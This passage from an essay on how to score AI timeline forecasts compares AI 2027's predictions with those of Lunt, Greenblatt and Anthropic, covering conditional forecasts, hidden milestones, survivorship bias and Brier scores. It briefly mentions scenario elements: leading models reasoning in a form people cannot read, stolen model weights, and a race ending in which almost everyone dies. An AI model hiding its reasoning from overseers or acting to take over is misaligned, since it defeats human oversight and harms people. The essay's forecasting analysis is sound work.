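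Forecasts that assume no slowdown are difficult to score because they no longer apply if one occurs. The AI 2027 forecasts have made this assumption consistently only since August 2026, so it is unclear whether the earlier dates depend on it. Even now, a forecaster whose predicted date passes without the event could point to a two-month pause somewhere and say the condition had failed. Publishing an unconditional probability beside the conditional one, or stating in advance how long a delay must last to count as a slowdown, would solve this problem.

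Outsiders may not know when a milestone arrives. A company could have AI that outperforms its best researchers for months before it tells anyone. Even Cotra, who works at METR, hadn't seen the unredacted version of its report on Anthropic. A question that resolves on public evidence may therefore count an early arrival as a late one, which is unfair to forecasters who predicted the early date.

The last obstacle is that forecasts can only be scored if people survive to score them, and in the race ending almost everyone dies. Suppose that 40 of 100 possible futures have very fast AI progress, and that half of those 40 leave no survivors. Of the 80 futures with survivors, only 20, or 25%, had very fast progress. A forecaster who correctly said 40% will therefore, on average, seem to survivors to have guessed too high. Questions that come due by the end of 2027 mostly avoid this problem, because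 even in the scenario the mass deaths don't start until 2030.

### Questions that resolve by the end of 2027

Several people have registered forecasts that conflict with AI 2027's. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) gives a long list of predictions, which Lunt wrote because he thought the scenario was very inaccurate and felt that being right wouldn't count unless he had said so publicly. He expects language models to plateau because he thinks they are good at recall and step-by-step logic but bad at making new connections. He calls the numbers behind AI 2027's takeoff forecast guesswork, but concedes that his own are too.

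| Question | Due | AI 2027 or its authors | Lunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI outperform human AI researchers? | End of 2027 | Probably better than the best of them, without a slowdown | It won't outperform most of them |
| Can AI help make a game of 2025 quality in a month? | July 2027 | Yes, in the story | No |
| Do leading models reason in a form people can't read? | End of 2027 | Yes, from March 2027 in the story | No, still in text |
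| Do Chinese spies steal a leading model's weights? | End of 2027 | Yes, in February 2027 in the story | No |
| Does an oversight committee with the power to pause AI discuss doing so? | End of 2027 | Yes, in October 2027 in the story | No |

The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Most of the entries for AI 2027 come from a story whose authors didn't think every detail was likely, and Lunt gives no probabilities, so calculating his Brier score requires guessing how sure he was. His prediction that AI would make no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident has already failed. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. Only Lunt can check his claim that AI improves his productivity by less than 25%.

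Greenblatt's disagreement with Anthropic is easier to score. The company said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which Greenblatt takes to mean a chance of about 50%. He gave it 6%. Anthropic scores 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives by his deadline of July 2027. Greenblatt scores 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does.

Greenblatt also worked out interim milestones to expect if Anthropic was right, by compressing AI 2027's timeline to 60% of its length. AI would speed up research engineers by 1.8 times in March 2026, almost three times in June and about five times in September. By December it would be able to do all their work. The speedups that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 are ahead of that schedule, but OpenAI's survey of its researchers implies a much smaller speedup, well behind it. Whether the schedule held depends almost entirely on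 which kind of survey is used to measure the speedup, and Greenblatt's milestones don't specify one.

A question about Anthropic's own safety policy would be more precise. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold is met when AI capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Forecasters could give one probability that Anthropic will announce by the end of 2027 that it has met the threshold, and another that METR will agree. METR's view matters because Anthropic has its own reasons to announce early or late. Forecasters could also state beforehand what evidence would overturn each verdict, as the two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness* does.
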